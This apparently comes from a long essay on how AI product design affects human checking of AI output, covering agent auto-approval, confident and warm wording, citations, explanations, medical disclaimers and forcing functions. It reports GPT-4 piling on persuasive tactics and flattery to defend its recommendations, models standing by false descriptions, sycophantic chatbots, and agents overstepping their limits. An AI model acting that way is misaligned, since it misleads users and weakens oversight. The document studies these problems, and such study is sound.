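Users can keep control of an agent without approving every command. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. An Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, but that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have replaced some approvals with watching and stepping in.

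The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that people who delegate more to agents don't generally compensate with other precautions. Developers who gave agents more freedom were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access. They also approved more actions without close review when the agent did ask.

Members of the Claude Code team told Willison that named engineers still review every change to the most critical code, while software alone reviews many changes to less central parts. They said the team built up to this over more than six months and is working towards not needing humans in the process at all.

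People can also miss faults when they review an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a laboratory study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the automatic tests. Participants were warned in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions, but they failed to fix 43 of 71 such faults. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

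They therefore fixed 39% of the faults, which is better than 13.6%, but the faults and participants differed too much for a direct comparison. The link with time suggests that the minutes saved on approval prompts could be useful for reviewing finished code. It doesn't show that people will use them that way, and a review at the end comes too late to stop a deletion or a leak.

The new default probably removes very little effective scrutiny for the typical Claude Code user, because that user was already applying very little. That makes it hard to call the change a dark pattern, even though Anthropic benefits from it. The old prompts were arguably the worse design, since they made users responsible for decisions that few were really making. A company would meet the three conditions for a dark pattern if it knew this, had a better alternative, and kept the prompts so that it could blame users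 for the damage.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same plans. Many people use these apps for work other than programming, but Anthropic's experiment covered only coding. In Yan's study, the people who decided on every action had only 18 requests to consider, each with a plain description, and they blocked about 60% of the oversteps. Auto mode may remove more useful scrutiny from users like them than from programmers who face hundreds of raw commands.

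## Confident wording, polished layout and conversational tone

An answer's wording and layout can discourage people from checking it, even when there is no button to press. They mostly affect how likely people think an error is, which is p in the earlier rule for when to check, whereas extra steps and forms mostly make checking take more time and effort.

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers about deposits are wrong, but its confident wording leads a tenant to guess 2%. A three-minute check costs £1.50 of the tenant's time. The check is worth £2.00, but the tenant thinks it is worth £0.80 and skips it.

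A company can shape the form of an answer through training, which gives a model its default style, and through the system prompt, a set of instructions the company adds before the user's first message. The interface design determines how the text looks and what appears around it.

### Confidence, polish and speed

People judge how sure someone is partly from tone. A colleague who is unsure about a deadline will usually hesitate or say so. A chatbot may give a right deadline and a wrong one in the same flat tone, so users can't tell from the wording which one to check.

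AI models' confident wording comes mostly from training. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that always guesses will outscore one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist quoted in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), calls these systems "plausibility engines" because developers optimise them for qualities such as speed and user satisfaction. Developers can use a system prompt to tell a model to express more doubt, but the prompt can't identify which answers are doubtful.

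Chatbots have often answered when they should have declined. Fortune (2025) reported a test of AI search tools in which all but Microsoft's Copilot were more likely to give a wrong answer than to acknowledge their limits. Copilot declined more questions than it answered. In a later test of five chatbots on 250 health questions, reported by BMJ Future Health (2026), the chatbots refused only twice, although the researchers had written the questions to invite bad answers. Chatbots can also express doubt without refusing, so neither test fully measures overconfidence.

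A polished layout can mislead people because it used to take work. Observer's *The A.I. Risk Nobody Audits* (2026), an opinion piece based on a company's own survey, argues that executives still treat a well-presented research deck as a sign that skilled people spent weeks on it. The survey didn't test formatting. The piece also describes a case where apparent quality stopped being a reliable sign of expertise. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting most new reports to its open source bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Writing a credible report used to take about as much expertise as finding a flaw. AI made credible-looking reports easy to produce, and Google's engineers had to check the new ones even though most were invalid.

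A chatbot's headings and tidy paragraphs come from its training and system prompt, and the interface makes them look like a published page. The company could display the same words as plain text, but long answers would then be harder to read and therefore harder to check.

Getting a complete draft at once also removes some of the moments when a writer would normally check facts. Someone writing to a landlord has to find out the deadline before writing the sentence that contains it, but someone who receives the whole letter in four seconds can send it without checking the date. The speed depends on the model and its hardware, but designers can limit the length through a system prompt or have the interface show an outline first.

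The amount of text may also be persuasive in itself. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and found that AI systems persuaded them more effectively than professional canvassers and champion debaters did. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. The experiments didn't measure whether people checked the claims, but readers have more to check when a response contains more claims.

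### A warm chatbot with a search button beside it

A friendly manner may make people more forgiving of a chatbot, or less likely to doubt it. In a 2025 study by Takayanagi and colleagues, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though it gave worse advice.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether warmth still matters when people can easily look things up. They asked 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each page showed a chatbot's answer with links to sources. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to open a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

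Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm chatbot's system prompt described it as "a warm, friendly assistant", and it rewrote the neutral answers without changing the facts. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. The warm style required no extra training, so a company could easily add or remove it.

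Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants were no more likely to visit these sites when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots were much less likely to visit them, while those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to. But participants rated their trust after answering the questions, so some may have reported low trust because they had just caught the chatbot making mistakes.

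Warmth had no clear effect on checking, but it roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with wrong answers. Someone with a 40% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have a 58% chance with the warm one. The margin of error is wide, so the 58% could be anywhere from about 42% to 72%.

This result shows why it helps to distinguish checking an AI's answer from relying on it. *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) points out that research often conflates the two. Someone can look at three websites, find that they disagree, and then side with the friendly chatbot.

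The effect was almost as large for right answers as for wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues stress that it was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but it narrowly missed significance for right ones (p = 0.057), and they didn't test whether the two effects differed. Warmth may make people agree more whether the chatbot is right or wrong, which helps them when it's right. Warmth also didn't significantly reduce the number of questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because some who rejected its answer chose another wrong one.

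Participants also found the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating it 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm version. Only seven mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust the answers, and four of those saw it as a bad sign. If warmth does affect people, most probably don't notice, which would make it hard to correct for.

Visiting more ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so a quick search could easily support the wrong answer. People who made more use of other AI tools got more questions right, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. The difference may reflect who used the tools rather than any help the tools gave. The sample may also be unusual, because most people who started the survey quit when asked to install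 the extension.

### Suggestions that move the user on

A follow-up suggestion can distract the user from checking the answer. After reading the answer about deposits, the tenant could look up the deadline or click on a suggestion to draft a letter. The click takes a second, and the letter then repeats the deadline as if it were settled. If the tenant later finds that the deadline is wrong, they have to correct the letter too.

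A follow-up suggestion written as the last sentence of an answer comes from training or the system prompt, while one shown as a button below the answer is part of the screen design. Joshi and colleagues list prolonging conversations among chatbots' tactics for keeping people engaged, and *DarkBench* (2025), a set of 660 test prompts, has categories for user retention and sycophancy. Neither measured whether people check answers less after a suggestion. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, all the warm answers ended with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot separate any effect of the suggestion from that of the friendly tone.

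A suggested prompt could also encourage checking. "Show me the official guidance" takes up no more space than "Draft a letter to my landlord", and a company could offer both.

### Challenging an answer in the chat

The easiest way to check a chatbot's answer is to ask it whether it is sure. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants did this. They used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

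In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes how GPT-4's replies escalated when consultants questioned its recommendations. It first produced more statistics in support of a recommendation. When the consultants persisted, it added apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but kept the same conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of tactics, such as claims to credibility and "we" language that presented the exchange as a partnership. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that some replies contained so much unrequested data that they could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own judgement.

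The study shows that these tactics occurred, but how much harm they did is less clear. Walsh gives no figure for how often consultants accepted a wrong recommendation because of them. Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. Without one, it is hard to tell whether GPT-4 was defending a mistake or a sound choice. Consultants who asked for a justification may also have wanted some of the extra statistics.

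The researchers blame a design meant to keep people using the product, but they didn't compare models trained in different ways. The problem also occurs outside business cases. *You can persuade AI models to accept falsehoods as truth, study shows*, a researcher's article from May 2026, reports a test in which researchers asked five leading models to describe nonexistent scenes from real films and novels. The models sometimes stood by their false descriptions when the researchers challenged them with facts.

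A chatbot that readily agrees it was wrong is no more useful than one that insists it was right. Axios describes the familiar case in which a chatbot admits a mistake and then makes another. A chatbot that gives in whenever someone objects will also abandon correct answers.

Challenging a chatbot's answer is informative only if the chatbot stands by right answers much more often than wrong ones. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the chatbot stands by 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If it stands by this answer, the chance that the answer is right rises only to 82%. If the chatbot stood by only 10% of its wrong answers, the chance would rise to 97%. Users rarely know these rates, and a fluent defence can make them feel that they have checked the answer when they have learned almost nothing. Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking answers outside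 the chat.

### Wording that expresses doubt

If confident wording leads people to accept too much, chatbots could say when they are unsure. Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 with medical questions, letting participants consult other sources. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), the study found that "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. But Yazan and colleagues note that participants with the AI were still less accurate overall than those without it.

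Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty would help. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and another saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and a fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

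The extra detail did not make people more careful. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no sign of uncertainty. Those who saw the diagram did fewer web searches and opened fewer links, perhaps because studying the diagram felt like checking. The bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers but did not make them agree with the AI more often. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, possibly because the questions were so hard.

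The displays differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the scores, so the level of detail may not explain the results. Villavicencio and colleagues also didn't select answers based on the quality of their confidence scores, because they wanted to reflect current methods, which often assign high confidence to wrong answers. A display that marks the wrong parts as doubtful can't direct people to the errors.

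### What calibrated wording would require

Wording is calibrated when it matches how often the claims turn out to be right. Of 100 claims a chatbot describes as "almost certain", perhaps 95 should be true, and of 100 it describes as "likely", perhaps 75. The wording also has to distinguish more reliable claims from less reliable ones. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time could attach "I'm 90% sure" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but users couldn't tell which answers to check.

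Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a user has time to check 150 and catches 80% of the errors among them. If the chatbot hedges every answer, the user has to choose at random and will catch about 12 errors. If it hedges only 150 answers and 60 of those are wrong, the user can check those 150 and catch 48. The other 40 wrong answers would still be worded confidently.

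Hedging every answer may also cause something like alarm fatigue, because 900 of the 1,000 hedges in this example would be on correct answers. This is an inference, and an experiment with eight questions is too short to test it.

To hedge selectively, a chatbot needs an estimate of its own chance of error. Villavicencio and colleagues describe three ways to get one. The first uses the probability the model assigned to each word it produced. They scored a word's uncertainty as 1 minus this probability, so a word with a 70% probability scored 30%. But this measures uncertainty about which word to use, which may not reflect uncertainty about the fact. A model that was equally likely to write "14 days" or "two weeks" would get a high uncertainty score even if it had the deadline right.

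Users can also ask the model how confident it is. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which chatbots often misjudged their own performance. Gemini, for example, did very poorly at a version of Pictionary without recognising it. But the researchers thought that when a chatbot reports low confidence, users should take this as a good sign not to trust the answer.

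A company can also ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. If the model gives a tenant a deadline of 14 days in eight answers out of ten and 30 days in the other two, the tenant has a reason to check. This takes about ten times the computing, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

The chatbot then has to express its estimate in words that people interpret the same way. "Probably" may suggest 60% to one reader and 90% to another. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), researchers had a model write 50 versions of each answer, ranging from high confidence to a refusal to reply, and had people annotate them. Developers could use data like this to match phrases to confidence levels.

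Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones in many of these studies. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier AI search tools had answered badly, but found that current models got most of them right. In February 2026, researchers writing for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about that day's news. Many of the chatbots answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but accuracy fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. A confident tone would suit most of those answers but seriously mislead readers about the rest.

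Current models can probably give a useful warning about some doubtful answers, but these studies don't show that they can reliably grade every claim. A company could measure the error rate itself instead of relying on the model's own estimate. If the chatbot got 20% of 500 housing questions wrong in a test, the company could write a system prompt that makes the chatbot express more doubt on that topic. The tenant still wouldn't know which housing answers were wrong, but would have a better estimate of p.

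### Whether a confident style is a dark pattern

A confident tone is appropriate when an answer is right, and hedging a right answer can do harm. Yazan and colleagues found that people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were less likely to accept its answer, even when it was correct. Confident wording should therefore be compared with calibrated wording, not with constant hedging.

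Kim and colleagues' results suggest that confident wording can itself cause overreliance, which supports the first two premises of the case for calling it a dark pattern. But wording is only one influence. Axios reports research from March 2026 in which service workers failed to validate AI content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors, a problem that more cautious wording would do little to change.

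The third premise depends on what the company knows and can do. A company benefits if users enjoy confident answers, but it can't easily provide calibrated ones if it can't estimate well when its model is wrong. In that case, uniform confidence is a technical weakness. But all three premises hold if the company's own tests show that a fifth of its housing answers are wrong and it keeps the confident tone because users rate confident answers more highly.

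A company can change how warm a chatbot sounds with a few lines in a system prompt, but the evidence that warmth harms people is weak, and many users like it. Joshi and colleagues recommend letting people customise a chatbot's social and emotional manner. That would respect users' preferences, but the people most affected by warmth may also be the least likely to turn it off.

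## Citations, explanations and warnings

Many AI products include source links, explanations and warnings, which companies present as ways to help people catch mistakes. But people may take a link or an explanation as a sign that the answer is sound, and then not check it.

### How often people open the sources

Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, at the top of many search pages, with links to some of its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025, about 18% of which produced a summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages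 with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

People who didn't click may still have cared whether the summary was right. Someone who wants to know when a film came out has little reason to open a source, and someone who half remembers the answer may only want a reminder. In about two thirds of all the searches, with or without a summary, people didn't click on a result.

The comparison also doesn't show that summaries caused the drop in clicks. Google produced one for 53% of searches of ten or more words, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a company's name probably wants to visit its website, while someone who types a full question may only want the answer. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which produced summaries, so some people may have seen different results in March. It tracked only the first three links in each summary,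 so the true click rate inside summaries could be somewhat higher than 1%.

Even so, source links that people open this rarely can't catch many errors, whatever people's reasons for ignoring them.

### What sources do to people's answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how sources and explanations affect the answers people give. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some responses came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

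| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants often agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources to a bare answer made people more likely to accept it when it was right and less likely when it was wrong.

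However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but left them closed. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Even those who opened a source got most of these questions wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate.

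When Theta was wrong, adding sources to a bare answer also raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 47.1%. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because participants' accuracy rose from 21.8% to 31.8%, but more than two thirds of their answers were still wrong.

Several participants wrote that the presence of sources made a response more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta when it gave none. In this experiment, however, Theta's wrong answers came with sources just as often as its right ones, so only the contents of the sources could help participants tell them apart.

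The study may even overstate how often people open sources when nobody is studying them. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The difference may be because being observed makes people check more.

### When the source doesn't support the answer

Real chatbots don't always cite sources as good as Theta's. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation by Liu and colleagues, in which people examined responses from popular AI search engines and found that they often contained inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. Google warns in its help pages for Gemini that the AI assistant may cite a document it didn't directly use for a piece of information, and can sometimes make up a source.

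A made-up source is fairly easy to catch because its link usually fails. A real page on the right topic that doesn't contain the claim is harder to catch. Suppose the chatbot's answer to the tenant links to a guide to deposits that takes six minutes to read. The tenant can stop after three minutes if the guide confirms the deadline halfway down, but has to read the whole guide to be sure the deadline isn't there. Unsupported claims therefore take longer to check than supported ones, and a tenant who gives up after four minutes may assume that the deadline is further down.

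### A whole document or the right passage

A link to the exact passage should reduce the work of checking an AI answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, tested a similar idea by having 162 people check 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

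| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The estimates in the last two rows follow from the averages above them and the 30% error rate.

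Showing paragraphs instead of the whole article cut the time by 28%, with no significant loss of overall accuracy. People who saw paragraphs also accepted fewer of the wrong answers, but they rejected more of the right ones. Irons and colleagues suggest that when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm an answer, people preferred to reject it. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, accuracy was lower with paragraphs than with the full text, though the difference could be due to chance. A link that opens the full document at the right passage would avoid some of these problems, because readers could see the surrounding text when they needed it.

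The experiment probably understates the advantage of a passage over an ordinary web link, because the full article was one click away in a side panel, with no paywall or cookie notice. Irons and colleagues replaced participants who didn't open the material, so their results show only how well people check material they have opened. Pew's results suggest that most people don't open sources.

### What happened to Google's double-check button

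In September 2023 Google announced an improved "Google it" button for Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. When a user clicked the button, Bard did part of the user's checking by looking for web content that supported or contradicted its answer.

In a May 2024 version of its instructions, Google said the button was directly under each response. A green highlight meant that Google Search had found content similar to a statement, and an orange one meant that it had found different content or nothing relevant. Neither colour showed whether the statement was true. A similar web page could contain the same mistake, and orange did not distinguish a contradiction from a lack of evidence, which call for different reactions. Still, the highlights gave users a place to start checking, and each one could lead to a page with more detail.

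By March 2026, Gemini's double-check button had moved into a "More" menu, so starting a check took two clicks, according to Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*. By October, the help page had become *View related sources from Gemini Apps* and no longer mentioned double-checking. It described a "Sources" button that opens a panel of links when a response has any. The missing instructions don't prove that Google removed the feature everywhere.

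A list of sources doesn't replace the older double-check button, which could highlight a particular statement that conflicted with other pages. With only a list, readers have to find the conflict by reading the sources. Moving the button into a menu also made checking slightly harder and left accepting as easy as before. Whether that reduced useful checking depends on how many people had used the button and how often its highlights were right. If hardly anyone used it, or if its highlights were often misleading, Google had a good reason to make it less prominent.

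### Explanations that are easier to check than the task

Many experiments have found that explanations don't reduce overreliance, and some have found that they increase it. Vasconcelos and colleagues thought this was because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one earlier study, people had to check an AI's estimate of the calories in a meal by judging its estimates for each ingredient, which was no easier than guessing the total. People in that position may as well accept the answer or work it out themselves.

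Vasconcelos and colleagues tested when explanations reduce overreliance on AI in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. When it was harder, explanations reduced overreliance, because solving the maze alone was much more work than checking the explanation. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow. In the final study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

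Explanations work unusually well for mazes because anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it reaches the exit. But a paragraph about housing law can sound equally convincing whether or not the rule it describes exists, and the tenant has to look elsewhere to find out. The maze results therefore apply best to explanations that contain their own evidence, such as a line-by-line calculation or a quotation beside a link to the original.

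### Explanations that mainly persuade

The explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were ordinary chatbot paragraphs. Adding one to a bare answer raised agreement from 67.2% to 78.2% when Theta was right, and from 78.2% to 82.8% when Theta was wrong. In both cases, it also more than halved the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

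Explanations also offset much of the benefit of sources. When Theta was wrong, 68.2% of people who saw only sources agreed with it, compared with 76.9% of those who also saw an explanation, almost the same as with neither. Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, so the combination is more typical of real products than sources alone. However, people also accepted right answers most often when they saw both.

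An explanation can expose an error by contradicting itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave figures that put Brazil's population at about half of South America's. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. Most people still agreed with a wrong answer when the same paragraph contained evidence against it, which is one reason Kim and colleagues suggest having software highlight contradictions.

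In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw AI explanations accepted about 60% of wrong answers, more than any other group. They also trusted the AI that supplied the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people who had the full article. But they didn't trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They had actually instructed that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. The result may therefore show what happens when a user mistakes a chatbot's defence of its own answer for a check, but it is poor evidence of what an honest second check would do.

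A company might still have good reason to provide explanations. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and people behave as they did in this experiment. With paragraphs from the source, they would accept about 10 wrong answers and reject about 150 right ones. With AI explanations, they would accept about 30 wrong answers and reject about 18 right ones. They would make far fewer mistakes overall with the explanations but accept three times as many wrong answers. That may be acceptable for film recommendations, but not for drug doses, where rejecting a right answer may only mean a second look. People might also behave differently with a system that was right 95% of the time.

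### Diagrams and tables

Visualisations can also make wrong answers more convincing. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues of experts who work with knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. Even these experts could place too much trust in wrong AI answers that came with helpful-looking visualisations. This fits the earlier finding that people who saw a diagram of an AI's reasoning did fewer web searches.

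Lee and colleagues saw something similar with plain tables. They asked five graduate students to check claims about food and disease using a chatbot that showed the facts it had retrieved in a table beside its answer. The researchers had planted errors in the system, for example by reversing whether a chemical was linked to more or less of a disease. The students showed signs of fixating on the chatbot's answer and trusting the tables too much. A study this small can only suggest problems to look for.

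A display of evidence makes it easy to examine what a system found, but users have to work out for themselves what it missed. In one example, the system was asked why spinach is good for gout. It recognised gout but failed to recognise spinach as a food to look up, and the only sign of this was that spinach was missing from a table.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Warnings take the least effort to add, yet they have become rarer in AI answers to medical questions, where mistakes can be dangerous. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They counted a response as having a disclaimer only if it made clear that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share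 of responses with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the average also fell between 2023 and 2024, from 12.4% to 7.5%. The researchers didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so some of the later responses may still have included that advice. They also used the models through developers' interfaces, so they didn't measure any warning that a company's app displays around the answer.

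Sharma and colleagues report a similar decline for medical images, with disclaimers falling from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks wrong, because their results for the four 2025 models average about 10%. Most of that average comes from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which still gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 gave none.

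One explanation for the decline is commercial pressure. O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study. Pataranutaporn thinks companies competing for users may be dropping disclaimers to win trust, because people will worry less about false medical advice and use the products more. Sharma and colleagues couldn't test this interpretation because they had no access to the companies' reasons.

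The other explanation for the decline in disclaimers is that the models improved and the warnings had little effect. Across the image tests, models that diagnosed more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (correlation of −0.64). But newer models tend to be more accurate, and companies could have dropped disclaimers over the same years for unrelated reasons, which would produce the same correlation. The study also didn't compare disclaimers with accuracy for the written questions.

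Even the early disclaimers were a poor guide to danger. In 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that believes nobody reads its warnings has little to lose by removing them and may gain some users.

### Whether warnings change what people do

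A warning may raise a user's estimate of the chance of error, but it doesn't make checking easier. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. Kıyak and colleagues found that the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues found that an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-written misinformation.

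People can doubt a chatbot and still be influenced by it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, examined this with 2,610 people. Each discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label, while the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The first stated only that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also warned that this could harm relationships and well-being.

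The label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither label reliably made people less convinced they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. With the stronger labels, people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the effects on perceived objectivity. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 0.2. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that would matter, so the experiment can't rule out a meaningful effect on this measure. It does show that any benefit was modest, even when a specific warning stayed on the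 screen throughout.

The experiment also concerned flattery, which may be harder to discount than a factual error. A tenant who doubts a deadline can look it up, but nobody can look up who was right in an argument with a friend. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether warnings about factual mistakes have the same limits.

Warnings may work better when they identify what to check. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. In all three areas tested, these people became better at detecting the system's errors and judging when to rely on it. A company that had measured its chatbot's error rate on housing questions, as in the earlier example, could publish the figure as such a warning.

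## Interfaces that prompt checking, and what they cost

Since people open few sources and ignore many warnings, some designers have changed the steps between getting an output and acting on it. A design can slow users down before they accept an output, point them to the parts most likely to be wrong, or do some of the checking for them. Researchers have paid particular attention to cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an output, for example by having them give their own answer first. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements.

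### Answering first, waiting and asking for advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing functions with 199 people. Participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained them, but picked the wrong ingredient to replace in a quarter of the meals.

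Some participants saw the suggestion at once. The forcing functions made participants either choose before seeing the suggestion and then decide whether to change their answer, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | All meals | Meals the AI got right (estimate) | Meals the AI got wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
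|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 40% | 49% | n/a |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 72% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing function | 57% | 67% | 27% | 48% |

The estimates follow from the other averages and the AI's 25% error rate.

Forcing functions made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but didn't significantly improve their overall performance. The estimates suggest this is because people also made less use of good advice, a drawback that Vasconcelos and colleagues point out too. When the AI was wrong, people with forcing functions still did much worse than people with no AI. The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly, so we can't tell from the experiment which is best.

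People found the forcing functions more complex but liked them only slightly less on average (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), and that difference could be chance. The correlations are better evidence of a trade-off. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into halves by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the advice was wrong, forcing functions raised the share who got the whole swap right from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it more, and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller increase could be chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient to replace, which makes the difference between them less clear. Only the first group liked the forcing functions significantly less.

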